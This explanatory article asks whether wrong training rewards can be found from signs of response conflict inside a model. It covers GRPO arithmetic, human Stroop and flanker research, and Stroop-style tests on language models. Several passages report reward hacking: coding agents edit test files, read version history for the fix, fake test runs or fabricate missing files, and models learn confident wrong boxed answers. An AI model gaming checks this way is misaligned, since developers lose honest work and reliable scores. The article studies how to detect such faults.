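# Can a Wrong Reward Be Detected from Conflict Inside the Model It Trains?

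## How can training reward a model for an answer it knows is wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score is wrong. For example, a geometry problem might ask for the area of a triangle, where the correct answer is 24 cm² but the answer stored in the training data is 48. Training then gives full marks to an attempt that ends in 48 and nothing to one that ends in 24. These numbers come from a real case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found while training Claude Opus 4.6.

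A misspecified reward is a training reward that scores some wrong or unwanted outputs above right ones. Developers have trouble spotting one from outside the model, because a score of 1 looks the same whether or not the attempt deserved it. But the model may have information that the scoring program lacks, because it can do the geometry. If its knowledge that the answer is 24 competes with a trained tendency to answer 48, the result would be response conflict, in which two incompatible responses are strongly active at the same time. Psychologists measure such conflict in people. If it also produces a measurable pattern in a model's text or internal numbers, called a conflict signature, developers could search for that pattern and trace it back to the bad label.

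### One training update

Each attempt at a problem, with its reasoning, actions and score, is one episode. The grader is the program that turns an attempt into a reward. For mathematics, it usually compares the final answer with a reward label, which is the stored reference answer. For code, it runs tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with fixed rules that matched answers, executed code and checked the format. No step solves the geometry problem again, so if the label is 48, the grader counts 48 as correct even if it is wrong.

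Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes every token (a word or piece of one) in an attempt more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

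Suppose the model attempts the triangle problem eight times, answering 24 seven times and 48 once. The rewards are seven zeros and a one, so the mean is 1/8 = 0.125. When each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of attempts and k is the number the grader marks correct. Here it is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.33.

| Final answer | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
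|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (correct) | 7 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 48 (matches the label) | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |

The update pushes the one wrong attempt up seven times as hard as it pushes each correct attempt down. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for a problem equals the standard deviation multiplied by a difference: the average direction that favours the attempts marked right, minus the average direction that favours those marked wrong. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly, and a single answer of 48 is enough to bring it to two-thirds of that maximum. As 48 spreads, the standard deviation grows, then shrinks, and reaches zero once all eight attempts answer 48. The triangle problem then has a perfect score, and the reward alone is not enough to tell it apart from a problem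 the model has mastered.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a derivation gets the same credit as the answer after it. Suppose all eight attempts contain an identical, correct derivation of 24, but one of them then gives 48 as its answer. On the shared derivation, that attempt's advantage of +2.65 cancels the other seven advantages of −0.38, so the remaining effect is on the final answer. The cancellation is less complete in practice, because real attempts differ in wording and length and a change made for one token also affects others. Still, training could plausibly teach the model to answer 48 while leaving its ability to derive 24 mostly intact. If the one attempt instead reached 48 through an algebra mistake, the update would reinforce that mistake, and the model might end up with a wrong derivation that agrees with its wrong answer.

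Now suppose that all eight attempts answer 24. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so the problem contributes no update. A wrong label affects training only once the model has sampled the answer it rewards. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can generate that answer and "inactive" if it cannot. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, every wrong label has an effect, because it adds to the error that training tries to reduce.

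Their formal definition sets the threshold at a probability of exactly zero. That is too strict to be much use, because a language model gives nearly any short string some small probability. The number of attempts matters more in practice. If the model answers 48 one time in a hundred, a group of eight attempts will include a 48 about 8% of the time. Over ten passes through the data, which makes 80 attempts, the chance of at least one 48 is about 55%, and the first one makes the next more likely. If the model answers 48 only one time in a thousand, the chance over 80 attempts is about 8%.

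Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. *DAPO* (2025), a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This saves computation but doesn't protect against a bad label, because the filter drops the triangle problem whenever every attempt answers 24 and keeps it the one time an attempt answers 48.

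One reward scheme in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a failed answer partial credit, up to half a point, for the progress that a second model finds in its steps, so even eight failures can produce an update. On the triangle problem, the scheme would rank the attempts ending in 24 by the quality of their working, but an attempt ending in 48 would still get the full point and score higher than any of them.

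### Wrong labels, exploitable graders, broken environments

Datasets that people use contain wrong labels like the 48. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training items from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). *RREDCoT* (2026) gives an error rate of "15", presumably per cent, for a public set of mathematics problems compiled from sources that were mostly supposed to be curated already.

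Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. When Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on answers they had confirmed to be wrong, it scored 8–10% lower than the same model trained on clean data. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports much milder effects from grader noise in coding tasks. The best average test reward was 0.892 with 5% false passes and 5% false failures, and 0.869 with 30% of each. It fell to 0.781 only with 50% of each. Most of these results come from single runs.

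The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate random errors from repeated ones. Random errors partly cancel out across attempts. Zhu and Kang object to earlier random-noise experiments because practical graders are usually deterministic, so they make the same mistake every time. If a problem is wrongly labeled 48, the model is rewarded for answering 48 on every pass. A training run can therefore look fine on average and still teach wrong answers to particular problems, so a method that identifies the individual tasks affected would be useful.

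Even when the label or the tests are correct, an exploitable grader lets a model earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that in coding tasks, a model can edit, wrap or fake the test run that determines its reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, measured how often such shortcuts occurred before the system's developers blocked them. Agents read the project's version history, which may contain the fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

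The exploit can be simpler than that. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a reward based partly on whether the answer is correct and partly on whether it is in a box. A model that cannot yet solve the problems learns to give confident, wrong answers in boxes.

Exploits spread by the same arithmetic as the stray 48. One success in a group of failures gets a large advantage, however it was produced. Training can therefore find an initially rare exploit and rapidly amplify it. *SimHack* (2026) starts from this pattern and tries to predict, before a run begins, when hacking will take over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the wider problem of measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

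A broken environment is a task that nobody could complete as intended, because a file or tool is missing or a test contradicts the instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, discarded one task because its instructions specified an Element as input while the test supplied a Document, so a programmer who followed the instructions would fail. If every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. But if one attempt in eight passes anyway, say by fabricating the missing file or guessing what the test checks for, the update favours that behaviour over honest failure. Faulty graders can also pass attempts that should fail. *LEGO-RL* found that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on what the agent did.

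These faults overlap, and a single task can have several. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to audit three pools of command-line tasks, and the model classified 35.8%, 10.1% and 3.3% of them as clean. The most frequent defect in every pool was a check so weak that a made-up but plausible output would pass, at 40.4%, 51.4% and 67.2%. The paper warns that the audit makes mistakes in both directions, so these percentages are approximate, but even a generous correction would leave many faulty tasks.

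The type of fault matters for detection because it changes which conflict to expect. With a wrong label, two answers compete, 24 and 48. With an exploitable grader, any conflict is between doing the task and getting the reward some other way. In a broken environment, there may be no correct response, and the model may know only that the task is impossible.

### What "the model knows" can mean

The claim that a model knows the answer is 24 needs a testable definition of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one, scores both using the model, and defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If 24 is the correct answer and 12, 36 and 48 are the incorrect ones, there are three pairs. A model that scores 24 above 12 and 36 but below 48 has a knowledge score of two-thirds.

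The definition is useful because it allows the scores to come from different places, such as the probability that the model gives to writing each answer or a reading of its internal computation. Across three open models and about 1,700 factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that the internal reading ranked answers better than any output-based score they tried, by a relative average of 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For the triangle, the interesting case would be a model whose output probabilities favour 48 after training while an internal reading still ranks 24 first.

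This is harder to apply to mathematics, because their questions concern stored facts, such as who someone's spouse is, while a model normally has to work out the area of a triangle. For mathematics, it is probably more natural to test the model's behaviour, by checking whether a copy saved before it trained on the problem usually answers 24 and whether the current model still derives 24 in its reasoning. Here, "internal knowledge" means information that researchers can read from the model's internals or elicit in some other way, whether or not the answer uses it. The term does not imply belief or awareness.

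Some faulty labels also don't conflict with what the model knows. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, the same base model had generated the wrong answers earlier, and they found that training on these answers mostly exploited errors the model was already inclined to make. When a label repeats the model's own mistake, the model has no better answer that conflicts with it, so a conflict detector can't catch the error.

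Reading a model's internal knowledge involves examining its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every token, and later layers use the lists to predict the next word. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but someone who sees only its output cannot.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. Researchers collect examples labeled with that property, such as answers marked right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Gekhman and colleagues got their internal scores this way, training the probe on different questions from those they tested. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

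A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many features match a concept that people recognise. In Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic found features relating to uncertainty and factual accuracy that became more active on tests of honesty over the course of training. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active, and their interpretation can be wrong.

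Anyone with access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, can read it without special tools. But GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the reasoning tokens along with all the others. The reward therefore partly shapes the reasoning, which may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Four conditions for detection

These tools can lead developers from a conflict to a faulty reward only if the model's knowledge of the right answer survives training. Yang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems, half of them with wrong labels. They compared the model's most common answer to each problem with the true answer. Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the clean ones, but later accuracy on the mislabelled problems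 fell behind. If this pattern is general, knowledge of the right answer is easiest to find early in a run, and a detector used late may find little of it.

For a conflict to occur, the surviving knowledge must also compete with the rewarded answer at run time, and it may not. A model could recognise the triangle problem, recall 48 and write it down without starting the derivation that leads to 24. A probe or a differently worded question might still bring out the correct answer, but no conflict would have occurred in that episode.

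The competition between the answer the model believes and the answer training rewards must also be measurable. It is easy to detect when the model openly wavers in its chain of thought. But one answer might become so dominant within a few layers that the other barely registers in the activations and is even less visible in the text.

Finally, the mark has to distinguish faulty rewards from other causes, above all difficulty. A model may hesitate between two answers because the problem is hard, even though the label is correct. A wrong label can also make an easy problem look hard. *RREDCoT* notes that its dataset included fairly trivial-looking problems rated "Hard" with no worked solution, and that almost all of them had wrong labels. Models kept failing these problems, quite possibly because the reference answers were wrong, and the pass rate alone would not have distinguished them from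 difficult ones.

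## How is conflict between two responses detected in people?

Psychologists create response conflict by giving people tasks in which one feature of a stimulus calls for one response and another feature calls for a different one. The experimenter decides which trials contain the conflict, so any difference between those trials and otherwise similar ones is a candidate marker of it. Ninety years of such experiments have produced markers in behaviour, muscles and brain activity, though researchers have long argued about what some of them measure.

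### Slower answers and more errors

In the best-known task, from *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935), 100 students named colours aloud as fast as they could. One sheet showed solid coloured squares, and the other showed colour words in mismatched ink, such as "red" in blue ink, where the right answer is "blue". Students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name 100 colours with the squares and 110.3 seconds with the words, which is 74% longer. They also left more errors uncorrected with the words, where 59% of students left an average of 2.6 errors each, compared with 32% who left an average of 1.2 with the squares.

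The mismatch slowed colour naming but had little effect on reading. When 70 undergraduates read the words and ignored the ink, mismatched ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, too little to be statistically reliable. Reading is a much stronger habit than colour naming, so colour naming hardly interferes with it. A second possible response therefore causes measurable conflict only if it is strong enough to compete with the first.

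Practice also shrinks the effect. Another group named the ink color of mismatched words every test day for eight days, and their times fell by about a third.

In the flanker task, people identify the middle letter of a row, pressing one button for S and another for H. The row SSSSS is congruent, because every letter is assigned to the same button, and SSHSS is incongruent. In the Simon task, people press a left or right button according to a light's colour and ignore which side it appears on. In both tasks, people respond more slowly and make more errors on incongruent trials.

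The delays are tens of milliseconds when people respond with a single button press. *Does conflict help or hurt cognitive control?* gave the same people both main tasks and found average delays of 31 milliseconds for the flanker task and 35 for a button-press Stroop task. The delays are much more dependable as group averages than as measures of individuals. *The reliability paradox* tested people in two sessions and measured how consistently they differed from one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The Stroop delay scored 0.60 and 0.66 in two studies, and the flanker delay scored 0.40 and 0.57.

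### Muscles and brain waves

Muscle recordings give more direct evidence of a second response than response times, which show only that something delayed the person. Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, put electrodes over the thumb muscles of 18 people doing a Simon task, with up to 2,304 trials each. On some trials the correct thumb pressed its button, but the muscle of the other thumb had already fired, too weakly to press anything. These partial errors occurred on 18.0% of incongruent trials and 7.5% of congruent ones. Responses were also slower on incongruent trials (391 milliseconds against 359), and people pressed the wrong button more often (7.8% of trials against 2.7%).

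The participants were students of neuroscience or psychology who knew what a partial error was and tried to notice after every trial whether they had made one. They still noticed only about a third of their partial errors, and they reported one on just 1.6% of the trials that had none. A competing response can therefore reach the muscles without the person being able to report it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, found partial errors on 10.8% of conflict trials and 9.3% of congruent trials when 47 people did a modified Stroop task. In their other experiment, with 66 people, conflict lowered confidence in correct answers from 12.56 to 12.50 on a 13-point scale. This difference was statistically significant but too small to identify a conflict trial.

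Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, and researchers average many trials to find the waves that follow an event. One of these, the N2, is a negative dip a few tenths of a second after the stimulus. *Neural Dynamics of Cognitive Control in Various Types of Incongruence* compared flanker conflict with two other kinds of mismatch, a change of rule and a change of response between trials. All three enlarged the N2, flanker conflict the most.

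However, the N2 doesn't always grow with interference. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, describes two picture-naming experiments from her laboratory. People found it harder to name a cat when the other picture in the block was a dog rather than a pen, but their N2 was smaller. When they had to swap the names and call the dog "cat", the N2 was larger. Both manipulations made naming harder, so a researcher who judged difficulty by the N2 alone would have been wrong about one of them. Nozari concludes that nobody yet understands these brain waves in word production well enough to tie them to a theory.

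The error-related negativity (ERN) is a sharp EEG wave that starts at about the time the muscles begin a wrong response and peaks 100–150 milliseconds later. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) attribute it to conflict that arises after the person has begun to respond. In fast errors, the hand often moves before the brain has finished processing the stimulus. Processing continues, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way. They cite a flanker experiment in which Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity in both hands. The error and its correction typically overlapped in time, and the ERN coincided with the overlap. In another experiment, participants had to wait two seconds before answering, which presumably gave the conflict time to settle, and their errors produced no ERN.

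Like partial errors, the ERN doesn't depend on awareness. Nozari and her colleagues asked people to type words they heard. The typists were unaware of 10–20% of the mistakes they corrected. When the typed text was hidden, an ERN followed both noticed and unnoticed errors, while a later positive wave followed only the noticed ones.

EEG also picks up midfrontal theta, an oscillation of roughly four to eight cycles per second over the middle of the front of the head. *(No) time for control* measured it from 200 milliseconds before a button press to 100 milliseconds after. Theta power was higher on incongruent trials than on congruent ones, F(1, 28) = 26.39. The average difference was about 0.95 times its standard deviation across participants. The increase was larger when the previous trial had been congruent.

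Researchers trace several of these signals to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe. In 1990, Pardo and colleagues first saw the ACC become more active on incongruent Stroop trials, using positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow. *Neural Dynamics of Cognitive Control* describes a later flanker experiment by van Veen and colleagues that separated two kinds of mismatch. Flankers can differ from the target letter but call for the same button, or they can call for the other button. Both kinds slowed people down, but the ACC became more active only when the buttons differed. If that result is right, slowing is a less specific marker of response conflict than ACC activity, because it also occurs when no second response is competing.

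### The conflict-monitoring theory

People concentrate harder when a task requires it, but earlier theories of attention didn't explain how the brain detects that need. They left control looking like a little person inside the head who "just knows" when to step in. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) monitors how much conflict is occurring and passes this information to regions that control attention, which then strengthen the processing that the task needs.

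They argued that this would explain why such different tasks activate the ACC. Some tasks require people to override a habit, as in Stroop's task. Others, such as thinking of a verb to go with a noun, have several acceptable responses, with none clearly the best. Errors in fast tasks also activate the ACC. In each case, incompatible responses are active together.

To measure conflict, the theory borrows a quantity called Hopfield energy from the study of neural networks:

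E = −ΣΣ aᵢaⱼwᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. Units for incompatible responses inhibit each other, so wᵢⱼ is negative and the minus sign makes E positive. If the weight is −1 and each pair is counted once, the conflict between two responses is the product of their activations. Two responses with activations of 0.5 each give a conflict of 0.25, while activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. If only one response is active, the conflict is zero, however strong the activation.

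The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had proposed that a measure of conflict should rise with the strength and number of the competing responses, and should peak when they are equally strong. The product meets these requirements if the total activation stays fixed, but it can be misleading when the total varies. Nozari points out that two responses at 0.3 have the same product, 0.09, as a pair at 0.9 and 0.1, although only the first pair is evenly matched. Berlyne's own measure multiplies the average activation by the entropy of the responses, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. The table compares the two measures, using each response's share of the total activation as its probability to calculate entropy in bits.

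| Response 1 | Response 2 | Product | Entropy × average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Botvinick and colleagues knew of Berlyne's measure but chose energy because it doesn't require converting activations into probabilities. The choice matters for applying the idea elsewhere, because the two measures can rank the same pair of cases differently.

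Neither measure depends on which response is correct. If the response 48 has an activation of 0.9 and 24 has 0.1, the product is 0.09, and it is still 0.09 if the activations are swapped. A Stroop experimenter doesn't need the measure to identify the correct response, because the ink colour determines it. Someone using conflict to look for wrong labels would need another way to find out which response is correct.

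To test the theory, the team took three published models of human tasks, left their settings unchanged and added one unit that computed the energy among the possible responses. In the Stroop model, energy was highest on incongruent trials. In 500 simulated trials of a flanker task model, energy was higher and lasted longer on errors than on correct responses.

The third model read four-letter words. Given all four letters, it settled quickly. Given only FI and two blanks, it activated FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE together, and energy stayed high until one of them won. The model was in strong conflict even though all four words were correct completions. Experiments on people fit this result. The ACC responds more strongly to nouns that suggest several verbs about equally than to nouns with one obvious verb. It also responds more strongly when someone answers "bell" with "hear" than with "ring".

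### Better performance after conflict

If conflict makes the brain strengthen attention, an incongruent trial should leave people better prepared for another one. Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992) first reported this effect in *Optimizing the Use of Information*, and researchers have since found it many times. Kerns, Cohen and colleagues linked it to brain activity in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*. In a Stroop task, greater conflict-related activity in the ACC predicted greater activity in the prefrontal cortex and larger adjustments in behaviour afterwards.

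But simple learning can produce the same pattern. In a flanker task with only two letters, a congruent trial that follows another congruent trial repeats either the whole display or none of it, and the same is true of two incongruent trials in a row. When the type of trial changes, some features repeat and others don't. The brain may briefly bind the features of each display to the response, so that a partial repeat retrieves the wrong response and slows the person down. This would make people faster on an incongruent trial that follows another incongruent trial, even if their attention didn't change.

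Adding more colours removes some of the repeats but creates a second problem. With four colours and half the trials congruent, the word "red" appears in red ink 50% of the time and in each other colour about 17% of the time. People can learn that the word "red" predicts the response "red", and the advantage they gain from this is larger after a trial that fits the prediction.

Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, designed a task to rule out feature integration and contingency learning as explanations. People saw a row of distracting arrows for 133 milliseconds, then a short blank, then a target arrow, and pressed a key for the target's direction. Left and right arrows appeared on odd-numbered trials and up and down arrows on even-numbered ones, so no feature repeated from one trial to the next. Each distractor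 appeared equally often with a matching target and with its opposite, so it predicted neither. In the first experiment, with 16 people, incongruent distractors, which pointed opposite to the target, slowed responses by 84 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 64 milliseconds after an incongruent one. Feature integration and contingency learning therefore can't fully explain why the slowdown is smaller after an incongruent trial.

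A meta-analysis of 311 experiments supports that conclusion (Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect*). The average effect was 1.11 standard deviations, and it was still 0.95 in the 99 experiments designed to minimise both learning problems. One test indicated publication bias, but a second method found no missing studies to correct for.

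The effect carries over only weakly to a different task, though. In experiments that mixed two tasks, it was 1.54 standard deviations within a task and only about 0.27 from one task to the other. It can also fail to appear within a task. The people who showed almost equal delays in the flanker and Stroop tasks improved after conflict only in the flanker task. A missing after-effect is therefore poor evidence that there was no conflict.

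The mechanism is also unsettled. In *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed that the 2001 Stroop model can't reproduce an effect in which interference depends on how often a particular word has appeared in mismatched ink, and they proposed a version that adjusts control for individual items. Gratton and colleagues had originally attributed changes in interference to what people expect to be useful. Nozari challenges this explanation by citing an experiment by Jiménez and Méndez in which people said, after a long run of congruent trials, that they expected an incongruent one. The conflict account predicts that their attention would slacken despite this expectation, and the after-effect was largest after these runs.

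### What does the cingulate signal measure?

Psychologists agree far more on whether the ACC signal exists than on what it means. The review *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* describes a continuing debate over whether the region detects conflict, time on task or the likelihood of an error.

The simplest reading is that the signal reflects time on task. People take longer on conflict trials, and a region that stays active while they work will produce a larger total signal on any slow trial. *EEG neural oscillatory dynamics reveal semantic and response conflict* offers some support for this, at least for theta. Midfrontal theta increased with response time, about equally strongly with and without conflict.

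The ERN is hard to explain by time on task, because the errors it accompanies are often unusually fast. Theta doesn't always rise with response time either. In *Midfrontal theta as an index of conflict strength*, people chose between two attractive options or between two unattractive ones, and they decided faster on trials with more theta. *Target Amplification and Distractor Inhibition* lists earlier studies that found positive, negative and zero correlations between the conflict-related rise in theta and response time. This inconsistency counts against a pure time-on-task account, but it also means that theta isn't a simple measure of how much difficulty a conflict caused.

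Another possibility is that the ACC responds to violated predictions. When incongruent Stroop trials are rare, each one activates the region more strongly. Botvinick and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people relax their attention when conflict is rare, so the word interferes more when it clashes with the ink colour. But rare events are also surprising, so the result fits both theories. The finding about verbs somewhat favours the conflict theory, since a person who says "hear" for a bell has chosen the unusual word without being surprised by any outside event. A defender of the prediction theory could reply that people can be surprised by their own responses.

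A third account holds that the ACC estimates the expected value of control, which is the likely benefit of concentrating harder minus the effort required. It is less of a rival than the other two, because conflict is one sign that extra effort would be worthwhile. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* combines the two ideas in one computer model. Conflict and the expected value of control should diverge when the stakes change but the stimuli don't, because a larger reward makes concentration more valuable without adding a competing response.

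Some critics reject the conflict account altogether. In *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, the psychologist Ardi Roelofs argues that several studies count against conflict monitoring by the ACC. The theory requires muscle activity for the wrong response to overlap with activity for the right one, but in one disputed dataset, from Burle and colleagues, the first ended before the second began. Nozari replies that other recordings do show an overlap. She adds that the gap between the two bursts of activity is a poor measure of conflict, because a stronger wrong response takes longer to overcome and so leaves a longer gap.

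This dispute matters less for detection than it might seem. The signal can be useful even if our theory of how it works is wrong, as long as we know what else triggers it. According to the rival accounts, those other triggers could be slowness, surprise and high stakes.

### When people know one answer and give another

In the tasks so far, the competing response comes from a distraction. A wrong label instead rewards an answer that contradicts something the model can work out. Among these methods, the nearest human counterpart is the concealed information test, a test for knowledge that someone is trying to hide. A suspect who knows which weapon a criminal used might see the names of several weapons and have to classify each as "old" or "new". The suspect is supposed to answer "old" only to a separate set of items learned for the test. To hide their knowledge, they have to answer "new" to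 the real weapon while recognising it.

*Assessing partial errors via analog gaming keyboards in response conflict tasks* describes an experiment in which Seymour and Schumacher recorded muscle activity in both arms during such a test. Hidden items were more likely than irrelevant items to produce weak activity in the arm used to signal recognition. In those cases, people gave one answer after their muscles had begun the other. Researchers hope to find something similar in a model that writes 48 after deriving 24. The similarity is limited because the participants were following an instruction to respond "new", whereas training gradually changes the response itself.

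Reward can create conflict too. People find it natural to act to win something and to hold back to avoid a loss. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* used a task that sometimes reversed this, so that people had to hold back to win or act to avoid losing. The researchers used a model of people's choices to estimate how strong the conflict was on each trial, and related it to midfrontal theta in healthy volunteers and in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This extends the theta marker from distracting letters to actions that reward encourages. The feedback in this task is correct, so when people must hold back to win, the pull towards acting is the mistake. With a bad label the reward itself is wrong, so the same marker would support the opposite conclusion about which response to trust.

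### From a marker back to its cause

Experiments on conflict mostly show that the marker tends to appear when there is conflict. Detection requires the reverse, that conflict is likely when the marker appears, and this doesn't follow from the experiments. It also depends on how often the marker appears without conflict and on how common conflict is.

A partial error is weaker evidence of an incongruent trial when incongruent trials are rare. Rochet and colleagues recorded partial errors on 18.0% of incongruent trials and 7.5% of congruent ones. In a typical experiment, half of the trials are incongruent, so a trial with a partial error has a 71% chance of being incongruent. If only one trial in a hundred were incongruent and the rates stayed the same, 10,000 trials would produce 18 partial errors on the 100 incongruent trials and about 743 on the 9,900 congruent ones. The chance that a trial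 with a partial error was incongruent would then be only 2.4%.

Psychologists get reliable effects from such noisy measurements by averaging over many trials. If someone could repeat the same trial 100 times, they would expect about 18 partial errors with incongruent stimuli and seven or eight with congruent ones, a gap that chance would seldom produce. But if a marker has a second cause, averaging won't remove that cause's effect.

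Response time depends on more than conflict. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) models the human vocabulary with a neural network that names colours while a word activates the same set of names. The network has no conflict monitor, and the strength of the word's influence was set to balance speed against errors. It reproduced Stroop's effect, taking about 55 steps longer with a mismatched word than with a matching one. But with no word at all it still took about 36 steps longer than with a matching word, because it lacked the help of a matching word. Most of the delay relative to matching trials can therefore arise without a competing word. In one condition of Guzda and colleagues' experiment, the delay even reversed. When people had to track an additional line on several trials in a row, they were 20 milliseconds faster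 on conflict trials than on congruent ones.

Partial errors avoid part of this difficulty, because muscle activity on the wrong side is itself evidence that a second response was active. Identifying the source of the conflict is harder, since 7.5% of the congruent trials also contained partial errors, even though nothing in those displays called for the wrong hand. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* makes a related criticism of later versions of the conflict-monitoring model. In these versions, "conflict" can arise from sensory noise, wandering attention or a bias towards one response, and these sources can produce far more of it than the clash between word and ink colour. The paper argues that the concept is nearly useless when it covers so much.

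Psychologists avoid the problem mostly through experimental design. They compare the same person on trials that differ in one respect, as Schmidt and Weissman did by balancing every repetition and pairing. The concealed information test compares a person's reactions to relevant and irrelevant items. A reaction to the name of the real weapon means little alone, but it becomes informative if the names of five other weapons, equally familiar and unpleasant, rarely produce one.

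## Do language models show the same conflict when two responses compete?

Researchers have given language models many of the tasks that psychologists use to create conflict in people. A competing answer often interferes with small models far more than with people. But a model has no response time in the human sense, so researchers have to look for subtler conflict in its answer probabilities and activations.

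### Stroop tests on models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. Plain text can't show ink colour, so the Stroop prompt pairs each colour word with a colour label, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word.

| | Correct, congruent | Correct, incongruent | Gave the word instead, incongruent |
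|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The distracting word accounts for about 84% of the models' errors on incongruent trials, which is the kind of error a competing response would produce. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy dropped by 4.3 percentage points more than in people, a difference that could be due to chance. Conflict had a smaller effect in the flanker task, where it raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points, compared with 5.9 in people. That difference could also be due to chance.

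The biggest omission in these text versions is response time. A standard language model runs the same number of layers for every token, so a one-word answer takes the same amount of computation with or without conflict. Conflict that would slow a person by 50 milliseconds without causing an error doesn't show up in the model's accuracy. The text versions also have no hand movements, so they can't produce partial errors. Because they present the colour as a word, they also lose much of the contrast between reading and naming ink colours.

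Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do the task with real coloured words. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images by pairing ten colour words with ten ink colours. They first tested CLIP, a model that scores how well captions match an image. On incongruent images, it picked the right word 97.8% of the time and the right ink colour only about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into nonwords, about 78% of its choices matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the ink colour, and the readable word causes most of the interference.

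In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Qwen2-VL, which writes its answers, named the ink colour correctly on 60.0% of incongruent images when given a short prompt asking for it. A longer prompt with an instruction to ignore the written word lowered this to 31.1%. Across further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A low score can therefore come from a misunderstood task as well as from a strong competing response.

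In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models on 4,410 questions. Conflict lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 56.7% on the ordinary tasks, and from 63.4% to 29.7% on "squared" versions that add a second conflict. On the ordinary tasks, large models did almost as well with conflict as without it. On the squared tasks, small models guessed, while large models scored above chance without conflict and below chance with it. Guessing can't produce a score reliably below chance, so the distractor must have led the large models to wrong answers.

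The "computation" in the title is the number of parameters, which the paper treats as analogous to human processing time. People also go through a stage of doing worse than chance when they have to answer very quickly. But the human curve compares the same people at different speeds, while large and small models differ in training as well as size. Letting one model reason for longer about the same images would be a closer test.

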